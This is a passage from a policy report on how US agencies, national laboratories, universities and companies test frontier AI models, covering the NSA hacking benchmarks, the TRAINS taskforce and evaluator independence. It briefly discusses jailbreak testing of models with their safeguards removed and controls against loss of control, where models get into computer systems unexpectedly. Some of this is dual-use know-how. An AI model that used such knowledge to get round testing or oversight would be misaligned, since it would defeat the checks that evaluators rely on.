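Under clause 6, each side appoints a coordinator, and the two expect to meet at least once a year. Under clause 8, if the departments need to exchange companies' proprietary information, the coordinators and their lawyers have to negotiate a separate agreement to protect it, which could delay a test of a model that is about to be released.

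Clause 10 of the memorandum excludes any transfer of funds, reimbursement or staff, and each department pays its own costs. NIST needs a separate contract, such as a strategic partnership project, if it wants a laboratory to do more than DOE is willing to pay for. Under the same clause, the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, so neither department could force the other to carry out its share.

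The memorandum lasts five years from the final signature, so it runs until August 2029 if NIST signed last. The departments can renew it or end it early by agreement, and either can withdraw with 30 days' notice. Its background section cites Biden's 2023 order on AI, but its legal authority comes from older statutes, so it did not lapse when Trump revoked the order. Neither department appears to have announced a withdrawal.

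### The TRAINS Taskforce

The memorandum connects only two departments. In November 2024 US AISI brought in others by forming the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. According to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), the first members were:

- DOE and ten of its laboratories
- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's chief AI office
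- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The ten laboratories include all three NNSA laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) and five from the Office of Science (Argonne, Brookhaven, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest). The other two are Idaho and Savannah River. Most of the seven laboratories that did not join specialize in subjects such as particle physics, fusion or energy technology, which have less to do with weapons or cyber attacks.

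The taskforce's members planned to develop new tests together, assess national security risks and hold joint red-teaming exercises. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological threats, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) sent Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI, and Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, according to PNNL (2024). Sending a psychologist makes sense because a model's danger depends partly on how people use it. Baweja described the taskforce as an opportunity to evaluate models before their release.

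Very little is public about what the taskforce has done since. In May 2026, NIST reported that evaluators from across the government regularly gave feedback through it. But the taskforce does not seem to have published a benchmark, a risk assessment or the results of an exercise under its own name. Some of this work would be secret, so the taskforce may have done more than it has published, but outsiders cannot tell how much model testing the ten laboratories do together.

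The taskforce's formal basis has also weakened. DOE presented the taskforce as a way to carry out Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, which Trump rescinded a month after NIST's statement. The center's current mandate still includes coordinating with DOE, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but does not mention TRAINS.

### The companies' agreements with the NIST center

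US AISI signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements gave the institute access to models and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, but Meta was not on the list, so Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* slightly exaggerated when it concluded that every major American frontier developer was taking part. Smaller developers and foreign companies were not on the list either, though the center can still test foreign models that are available to download.

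The companies frequently give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers can't tell whether it is unable to provide dangerous information or would provide a great deal of it after the right jailbreak. Testing the versions with weaker or no safeguards measures what the model can do, and testers need a second round with the safeguards on to learn how well those work.

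The agreements allow classified testing, but the center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably run most of the classified tests. NIST has not reported how many classified tests there have been or whether laboratory staff took part.

The center had completed 40-plus evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since the first agreements, which is a respectable pace for a small office. This shows that companies do bring in their models, but it is little evidence of how thorough the testing is. NIST has not published a list of the models, the risks or the results, and one evaluation could be anything from an afternoon of benchmark questions to weeks of red-teaming. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

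### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create two things.

The first is a classified set of benchmarks for how well AI models can hack. The agencies must set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that this decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. NIST has a say in designing the system, but the NSA does not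 have to consult NIST's director about a particular model.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before the public gets it. The public may therefore have to wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe.

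The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies can decline to join the framework but cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. In practice, the NSA would struggle to benchmark an unreleased model that its developer refused to share. It could test the model after release, as any customer could, but that would be too late to influence the launch.

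The order also requires CISA to issue binding instructions on cyber defense to civilian agencies, expand programs that use AI for defense, and help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, which may include covered frontier models. CISA works with the Treasury and the NSA on a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027, and that the order relies on existing budgets.

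The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but did not publish it. An official told Axios that the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day, and public knowledge of it comes mainly from unnamed people briefed on that meeting.

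Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several agencies would review the models, which would be kept in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. The White House encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so testers would see a nearly final product but have little time to get anything changed.

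The limit on employees could be the most significant of these terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads it as a restriction on the company's own staff. If she is right, the framework would address the risks of companies using powerful models internally before release, which many earlier proposals omitted. She also points out that excluding open models means the government would not review the Chinese ones that worry it most. Those developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review anyway.

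Five weeks later, even the companies involved were unsure how the system worked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials had not let them scan or photograph the final document, so they had to rely on memory. They did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models were covered. The White House replied that it was continuing to work with the industry. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

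It is also debatable how voluntary the reviews are. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI then worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cyber model. No rule required either company to cooperate, but the export controls on Anthropic's models gave them a strong reason to.

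### DOE's place under NSPM-11

The order does not mention DOE. Three days later, Trump signed a companion memorandum that does, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. DOE has four main tasks under it:

- It helps plan secure computing facilities for national security agencies, including a range for testing AI.
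- It forms partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced AI, along with the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence. These may include joint red-teaming, security research and help with vetting staff.
- It develops AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission.
- It sets up exchanges with the same agencies for sharing data and models.

The deadlines for the computing plan, the partnerships and the exchanges fell in September and October 2026. None of the four tasks is to test commercial models for weapons knowledge. The NSA and the director of national intelligence, not DOE, write the standard methods for testing AI in national security systems.

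NSPM-11 also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) listed the commerce secretary among its recipients, but NSPM-11 does not. The NNSA no longer has a presidential instruction to develop rapid tests for nuclear risks, and agencies no longer have to send their test results to the NIST center within 30 days. The nonbinding memorandum with Commerce is now the main public document that gives DOE the lead on testing for nuclear risks. Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, which might assign the laboratories more work.

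One provision that could matter for research at the laboratories requires agencies to give priority to research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Controllability means the ability to monitor and correct a system. The laboratories have not had such a strong instruction to work on these problems before, but it depends on funding from Congress, and the aim is to make AI dependable for government missions.

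### From a company's notice to a report

An invented case shows how the process might work. A company called Quillon has built a closed model, Wren, and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 March 2027, so the 30-day window opens on 30 January. In the table, "documented" means an official text supports the step, "reported" means journalists learned of it from unnamed sources, and "inferred" means it is a reasonable guess.

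| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Quillon tells the NIST center about Wren and signs a testing agreement. | Documented: the center is the main contact for developers and makes such agreements. |
| 2. Quillon asks whether Wren is a covered frontier model. | Documented: the order lets developers ask. Which office Quillon should contact is unclear. |
| 3. The NSA runs its hacking benchmarks, and its director decides that Wren is covered. | Documented, but how the NSA gets access at this point is inferred. |
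| 4. On 30 January, Quillon provides Wren without its safeguards, in a secure facility that logs every use. | The 30 days are documented. The security measures are reported. Removing the safeguards is documented for the NIST center and inferred for the NSA. |
| 5. The NIST center tests Wren on biology, chemistry and hacking. | Documented as the center's job. Doing it in the same 30 days is inferred. |
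| 6. Laboratory staff with clearances question Wren about nuclear weapons. | DOE's lead is documented. That a laboratory would test this model, and when, is inferred. |
| 7. The testers compare their findings through TRAINS. | Documented as regular practice in May 2026, inferred since then. |
| 8. Quillon receives a report. | The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". A single report covering all the risks is inferred. |
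| 9. Quillon decides whether to release Wren. | Documented: the order creates no licensing requirement. |

Step 3 is circular. Quillon gives the government access because Wren is covered, but the NSA needs access to find out whether Wren is covered. Quillon would probably provide some early access or describe Wren's capabilities, and officials would then make a preliminary judgment. One person told Axios in September that companies were basically expected to know when they were building a frontier model.

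Steps 5 and 6 may not belong to the same process as the others. The NSA's benchmarks measure hacking, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a system of cybersecurity tests. If the framework covers only cybersecurity, biological, chemical and nuclear tests would take place under the NIST center's agreements or DOE's own arrangements with companies. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, Quillon might deal with one joint review. No public document settles this, and Wren could pass the NSA's review before a laboratory has tested it for nuclear risks.

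The 30-day limit gives testers enough time to run many benchmarks and do a fair amount of red-teaming, but not to repeat the eight-week trial in which novices tried to complete biology tasks with AI. Any measurement of uplift on that scale would have to use an earlier version of Wren or wait until after release.

Secrecy also limits what the laboratory could report to Quillon. It could say that some of Wren's answers are concerning, much as the NNSA labeled prompts for Anthropic's classifier, but it could not say which technical details were correct, so Quillon would have to block a whole topic instead of one dangerous fact.

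### Setting the standard and judging by it

The NSA helps set the threshold for covered frontier models, and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch a mistake. A dangerous model could miss the review if the threshold is too high, while companies will face needless delays if it is too low. Outside researchers cannot detect either error because the benchmarks and the threshold are classified.

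The White House does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. Its remark about not broadcasting unclassified material was a reply to complaints about the unpublished framework. A defender of the order could say that the NSA knows more about hacking than almost any other organization, and that developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test. These are good reasons to let the NSA write the questions and keep them secret, but they do not explain why the same agency should have the final decision. The director must first consult several other officials, who have no veto.

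Others object to the NSA's role for different reasons. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian-led body in charge, told Fortune that oversight of AI belongs in an agency that people can see and question. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Anthropic might well hesitate to give the NSA its most valuable product because the agency is part of the Defense Department, which designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after a dispute over autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reported that two lawsuits between the company and the department were still unresolved in May.

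The federation proposes that FFRDCs check the evaluations while the government keeps the final decision. It suggests four that work for the Defense Department, including MITRE's security engineering center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, but none of DOE's laboratories. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But the federation's main complaint is about the NSA's power, and a center that relies on Pentagon funding is less independent of the NSA than of OpenAI. A second technical team could still find errors in the benchmarks, even if it was reluctant to challenge the NSA's judgment.

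The administration has since turned to outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump, agreeing to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a form of loss of control that the NIST center's mandate does not mention. The auditors will be independent of the NSA but paid by the companies they audit.

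## What do universities and independent research bodies contribute?

Universities and independent research bodies produce much of the AI safety research that outsiders can read and check. A university team can publish a new way to attack a language model, and other teams can try to improve on it. The students who did the work often go on to jobs at laboratories and AI companies. But a university usually cannot judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, because that requires people with security clearances. Private evaluators can often move faster than a university or a laboratory. For example, METR, a California nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks by themselves, can sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer and test an unreleased model within weeks, if the developer is willing.

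### Universities that run laboratories

Universities run or help run more than half of the 17 laboratories. Princeton manages the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, Iowa State manages Ames, and the University of Chicago manages Argonne. The University of Tennessee runs Oak Ridge with Battelle, a nonprofit research company, and the University of California is a partner in the companies that run Los Alamos and Livermore.

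These contracts probably help AI safety mainly by making it easy for people to move between campus and laboratory. Some people hold joint appointments, such as Rick Stevens, who has led computing research at Argonne while a professor at the University of Chicago. The University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge also train doctoral students together at the Bredesen Center. The contracts do not give the campuses access to classified work.

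DOE pays for other students to visit. Its Computational Science Graduate Fellowship requires doctoral students to spend 12 weeks at a laboratory, and a separate Office of Science program sends graduate students there for three to 12 months. Both cover many sciences, so presumably only a few of these students work on AI safety. DOE clearances generally require US citizenship, which excludes many foreign students in American computer science departments from weapons tests.

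*Decoding Compressed Trust*, the 2024 study of compressed language models, is an example of a joint project. A researcher at the University of Texas at Austin led the team, which included people from Livermore, Drexel, MIT, the University of Illinois, Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. They tested three models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as privacy, fairness and resistance to attack. Storing each parameter in 4 bits left a model about as trustworthy as the original, but using 3 bits or pruning half of the parameters seriously damaged its trustworthiness. The team released its code and compressed models so that anyone could repeat the tests, which would be impossible for most of the laboratories' work on weapons knowledge. The models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently to compression.

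### Shared computers

Few universities can afford the computers needed to study large models. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers and teachers computing time, data, models and training. According to DOE (2024), nine federal agencies took part, along with companies and nonprofits. The pilot had four parts: NAIRR Open, NAIRR Secure, NAIRR Software and NAIRR Classroom.

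DOE and the National Institutes of Health led NAIRR Secure, a program for research on data that must stay private. DOE had planned to retire Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer at the end of 2023 but kept it running until October 2024 for the program. Researchers on Summit could also use CITADEL, which Oak Ridge built with the Department of Veterans Affairs to analyze veterans' health records without exposing them. "Secure" refers to patients' privacy, so the program does not give universities access to the laboratories' classified machines.

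DOE also offered time on Argonne's AI Testbed. NSF announced the pilot's first 35 projects in May 2024, and eight of them ran on DOE machines.

Companies also contributed; OpenAI, for example, offered credits for using its models in safety research. Such credits normally give researchers access to the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, rather than the less restricted versions that developers give the NIST center.

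The pilot continued after the Biden administration ended. In August 2025 it added a track for longer collaborations between research teams and the organizations that supply resources, according to *Two Years In* by OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software. OpenMined then won approval for a project that uses small language models to remove identifying details from medical text. In 2025 NSF also began looking for an organization to run a permanent operations center for the resource.

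### The National Science Foundation's money

NSF pays for most of the basic computer science research that the federal government funds at universities. Its main program with safety in the name, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had a budget of $20 million, part of which came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The program funded research on ways to guarantee that a complete system, such as a self-driving car with all its sensors and software, behaves safely even in conditions its designers did not expect. NSF awarded the first $10.9 million in October 2023.

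NSF has spent far more on its AI institutes, university-led centers that typically get about $20 million each over five years. By May 2023 there were 25, with total funding of around $500 million. Many use AI for a particular subject, such as farming or teaching, but a few deal with safety in some form:

- The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, led by the University of Maryland, studies how to involve the public in designing AI systems and how to make those systems deserve trust. NIST helps to fund it.
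- The ACTION institute, led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, develops AI agents that defend computer networks.
- An institute at Brown University, which NSF announced in July 2025, works on trustworthy AI assistants, especially for mental health.

The Brown institute was part of a $100 million round of awards that also renewed several older institutes. The awards came just after the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57 percent, from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion, while largely sparing AI. Congress instead gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, a cut of about 3 percent.

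AI safety therefore fared better than the original proposal suggested, but individual grants can be canceled even when total funding is stable. NSF canceled more than 1,500 grants in 2025, many on diversity or misinformation. Researchers who study deepfakes or bias in AI models could reasonably worry that their grants would be next. That summer NSF also suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, during a dispute between the university and the Trump administration, until a federal judge ordered it to restore them.

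### The NIST consortium

NIST's main link with universities and companies is a consortium it set up alongside US AISI. In November 2023, NIST (2023) invited organizations to apply and required those it accepted to sign a CRADA. More than 200 had joined when the consortium started work in early 2024, and membership later passed 280.

NIST requires members to contribute. It asks for expertise in subjects such as measurement, security, psychometrics or economics; for models, data or products; and for computing infrastructure or meeting rooms. On its application page, NIST now calls the field "super intelligence", in line with Trump's order, so applicants may offer skills in "Super Intelligence Metrology".

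The consortium's achievements in its first two years are hard to judge. FedScoop found in May 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, although it had promised at the start that the work would be "open and transparent". Members first met in person on 7 December 2024 at the University of Maryland to review the year's work and plan the next, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. They may know more than the public does, since NIST promises them a full list of activities with goals and outcomes.

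On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a wider purpose, which includes encouraging the use of American AI. NIST divided the work among six task groups:

- **Testing standards** writes early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements. Private standards bodies then take over the drafts.
- **Risk annotation** develops tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI in use.
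- **Evaluation methods** looks for gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
- **BENGAL**, run with the intelligence research agency IARPA, studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and weakness to attack in language models, so that intelligence analysts can rely on them.
- **Documentation cards** writes standard templates for describing data, models and tests.
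- **Chemical and biological security** shares new ways of measuring these risks. NIST is restarting this group from the old consortium.

BENGAL, whose full name begins with "Bias Effects", includes misinformation among its subjects. The AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove misinformation from its risk framework, but the subject evidently remained acceptable in research meant to improve intelligence analysis.

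The chemical and biological group is the closest to the laboratories' own work. However, no DOE laboratory appears on the membership list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026, and CISA is the only federal member. The notice by NIST (2026) allows organizations that cannot legally sign a CRADA to join under a different agreement, so the contract is not necessarily the obstacle. The laboratories may prefer to work with NIST through the TRAINS Taskforce, where they can discuss secret findings.

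The October list has 190 entries, including a few duplicates, about a third fewer than the earlier total. NIST does not explain the drop, but existing members had to sign an amendment to stay, and some may not have signed yet. About 40 of the entries are universities or parts of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are members, as are METR, RAND and MITRE. MIT Lincoln Laboratory was on NIST's original list (NIST, 2024), but the October list includes only MIT itself, not the laboratory.

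NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* requires each member organization to name in its contract every person who contributes, even informally or briefly. A professor who wants a student's help with an experiment therefore has to wait until NIST has signed an amendment. The contract also gives members one approved paragraph to use when they talk about the consortium in public, and NIST warns that it will act against anyone who goes further. Members can repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST drafts of any outside pieces, such as op-eds, for clearance.

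These rules appear to cover statements about the consortium, not all of a member's research. Without them, a company might use its membership to suggest that NIST had endorsed its product, which the approved paragraph explicitly denies. But they also make it difficult for a member to complain publicly that a task group has stalled or that NIST has ignored its advice. This matters because NIST publishes little about the consortium.

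The approved paragraph also states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, which only develops methods. The work was due to restart "in earnest" in August 2026, so there has been little time for results.

### What evaluators give the NIST center

Some outside bodies have their own agreements with the NIST center. In slides presented in March, NIST (2026) lists METR, RAND, Scale AI, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Illinois, the think tank CSIS and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The agreements let the center use private benchmarks, share its improved versions of them, and see proprietary data on how AI is spreading through the economy.

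The outside bodies supply the center with tests, while developers give it access to their models and waive the usual terms of service so that testers can try to jailbreak them. Nothing in the slides suggests that METR or RAND sees unreleased models through NIST. An evaluator that wants to see one has to ask the developer.

Private benchmarks are valuable because models are less likely to have seen the questions in training. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those tests than on new questions of the same difficulty. Scale therefore made sure that models had not seen DualChem's questions. SecureBio took similar care with a virology test it helped write in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent of that test's questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in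 their own specialties.

Fenkell also proposed that companies like his build the tests while the government analyzes the results and makes policy. He said Scale could repeat the process for any subject officials choose. This would help a center with so little money, but the center would then depend on the evaluator's judgment about what to ask, and officials could not find a danger in the results if nobody had written a question about it.

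Research centers that work for the government also contribute tools and studies. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several of these centers, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of methods for attacking AI systems. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon has coordinated responses to software vulnerabilities since 1988, and in 2023 it formed a team to do the same for AI. RAND published an early uplift experiment in January 2024. Teams planned biological attacks with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The experiment tested only planning, so it didn't require a wet laboratory and couldn't measure the practical skills that Los Alamos later examined.

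### Testing what nobody wants to share

Evaluators often need information that its owners will not share. Suppose a university wants to test how well a company's unreleased model detects diabetes in hospital records. The hospital cannot send out its patients' records, and the company fears that somebody will copy the model.

On 27 March 2026 the NIST center signed a CRADA with OpenMined to look for ways to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). They will use OpenMined's open-source software, including PySyft.

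PySyft brings the question to the data instead of the other way round. In the simplest case, it works like this:

1. The hospital keeps its records on its own server and publishes a fake data set with the same layout.
2. The university writes its test and tries it out on the fake data.
3. It sends the test to the hospital, which reads the code and decides whether to allow it.
4. The hospital runs the approved test on the real records and returns only the result, such as the percentage of correct diagnoses.

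This protects the records but not the model, which the hospital would have to run. To protect both, the two sides can use a processor that keeps its memory encrypted while it works, so that neither can look inside.

A single number can reveal private information if people can request it repeatedly. For example, a dishonest tester could submit a fake model that diagnoses diabetes in everyone. It scores 60 on 500 patients because 60 of them have diabetes. The tester then runs it again without one patient. The score falls to 59 if that patient has diabetes and stays at 60 otherwise. The hospital can prevent this by limiting the number of runs or by adding a small random error to each score, though the error also makes honest results less exact.

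Letting the data owner approve the code, as the hospital does, is a drawback when the owner is also the subject of the test. An AI company that used the same system for its own usage logs could reject any test likely to embarrass it, because the software makes it safer to agree to a test but cannot force the company to agree.

The system also would not let a university test nuclear knowledge without help from people with clearances. NIST says the research might help measure, for example, effects on workers' productivity, and it plans to use the findings for voluntary standards and advice. It has not announced a budget or a deadline for the project.

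### Who pays, who grants access and who controls publication

"Independent" can mean independent of AI companies or of the government, and few evaluators are fully independent of both. The table shows the usual arrangements, but individual contracts may differ.

| Body | Who pays | Who grants access to models | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | NSF, other agencies, foundations, some companies | Mostly nobody, since they use public models | The researchers, unless a contract limits them |
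| RAND | Mostly federal agencies, also foundations | Developers, or nobody for public models | RAND, with security review of some government work |
| MITRE | Federal agencies, including NIST | Usually the sponsoring agency | MITRE and the sponsor |
| Software Engineering Institute | Mainly the Defense Department | Usually the sponsor | The institute, after government review |
| METR | Donors | Developers | METR, with occasional exceptions |
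| Scale AI | Companies and government customers | Developers, or nobody for public models | Scale, and its partner in joint work |

RAND, MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute get little money from AI developers but depend heavily on the government, which matters if they are asked to judge whether an agency has tested a model properly. MITRE has run a cybersecurity research center for NIST since 2014. In December 2025, NIST announced a $20 million investment in two AI centers with MITRE, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure. In August 2026, NIST made both centers part of its contribution to the Genesis Mission (NIST, 2026). MITRE would therefore be a poor choice to audit NIST's testing program, though it could check the NSA's benchmarks with less of a conflict of interest.

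RAND also has private donors, including Open Philanthropy, which gave it more than $15 million in 2023, largely for work on AI and biosecurity. The foundation's leaders take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and critics in Washington complained that its money was shaping policy. But RAND's biological experiment found no significant uplift, an unlikely result if a donor worried about such risks had dictated the findings.

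Scale AI has a more direct conflict of interest. It tests developers' models, and Meta, itself a developer, bought a 49 percent non-voting stake in the company in June 2025. Scale has an incentive to be lenient with Meta's models even though the government chose DualChem's subject, and outsiders would struggle to detect leniency because the questions are private.

METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Its weak point is that it relies on developers for access. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said its other reports had not required such approval. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot know whether the review changed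 the report.

A developer can also decline to invite an evaluator back, which gives METR a reason to be tactful even when nobody edits its reports. But a developer gains little from a favorable report by an evaluator nobody trusts, so METR has some bargaining power, especially if several companies want its approval.

Universities have the most freedom to publish, but they usually see a model only after its release. A team that finds a serious flaw can warn the public and push the developer to fix it, but a fix to an open model will not reach the copies people already have.

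## What do the laboratories and AI companies exchange?

AI companies supply the laboratories with models, chips and engineers. In return, the companies get scientific data that is not on the public internet and help from specialists who can tell when a model's answer is wrong. Most of this work applies AI to science, but it still matters for safety testing because some laboratories now evaluate models from companies whose products they use.

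### What each side brings

Developers are running short of good new training data, and the laboratories have plenty. CSIS describes two kinds. The first is decades of archived results, though much of this material needs work before a model can learn from it. The second is new data from the laboratories' supercomputers, which can simulate nuclear reactions, weapons effects and the decay of materials on a scale that nobody else can match. A model trained on simulation results can help design the next simulation, whose results can train a better model.

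The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget law, calls the products of this cycle "self-improving AI models". Safety researchers usually use that phrase for a more drastic process in which an AI system redesigns itself.

The laboratories also give AI companies demanding early users. A physicist who has spent 20 years on fusion will notice errors that most customers would miss. A company whose model runs on a weapons laboratory's network can show other cautious buyers that the model works under strict security.

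Companies offer the laboratories hardware, AI models and engineers. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) list three supercomputers that it is developing with companies: Lux with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and NVIDIA. The startups Cerebras and Groq supply specialized AI chips, according to EnergyNow (2025). Anthropic offered the department its Claude models and a dedicated engineering team, which would develop AI agents, "skills" (packaged instructions for particular tasks) and links based on the model context protocol, a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools and data. Such a link might let Claude start a simulation or read an instrument. This makes the model more useful, but it also makes mistakes more serious, since a model that controls equipment can damage it.

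### Company models in the laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) says that researchers at all three NNSA laboratories now share the models. Ordinary customers send their questions to a company's servers, but a copy of the model on Venado lets the laboratories keep theirs on their own machine, which matters when a question could reveal something about a weapon. OpenAI, in turn, has to trust a laboratory with a valuable model's files.

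OpenAI does not say whether the models on Venado refuse the same questions as its public models. Safeguards designed for the public would probably block some legitimate weapons research. A version without those safeguards would be more useful to the laboratories, but also more dangerous if somebody stole it.

On 28 February 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session". They brought problems from their own fields, judged the answers and gave structured feedback for the companies to use in developing later systems. At an assumed $150 an hour, eight hours of work from 1,000 scientists would be worth $1.2 million. Neither DOE nor the companies seem to have published how often the models were wrong, so outside researchers have learned much less from the session than the companies did.

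### The Genesis Mission and the 24 memoranda

Trump's order of 24 November 2025 turned these separate projects into a national program, the Genesis Mission. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the energy secretary to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that combines supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and tools for automated experiments. DOE had 60 days to propose at least 20 research challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. It announced 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, according to the University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026).

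On 18 December 2025 DOE announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but not Meta. Many of the other organizations make chips or servers, or rent out computing power. Each organization had either answered a public request for information or already had a relevant project with DOE and the laboratories. Amazon's cloud business, for example, was developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. Radical AI, a New York company that runs a robotic laboratory, had no DOE project and negotiated a memorandum to suit its specialty.

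OpenAI describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating work. Any project needs a follow-on agreement. The company names fusion energy as a possible subject and mentions "rigorous evaluation", apparently of how well models do science. NVIDIA lists subjects such as manufacturing, robotics, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Neither company mentions tests for dangerous capabilities. DOE does not appear to have published the memoranda, so outsiders cannot check whether any include terms on safety.

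DOE created the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to organize these partners. TechWerx, an intermediary operated by the research institute RTI International, administers it, according to DOE. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that by July the consortium's members included all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations.

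### What the documents require on safety

The Genesis order requires the platform to meet federal rules on classification, cyber security and supply chains. DOE must set strict standards for outsiders who use its data, models or computers, and vet the people who seek access. It must also write standard agreements for sharing data and models.

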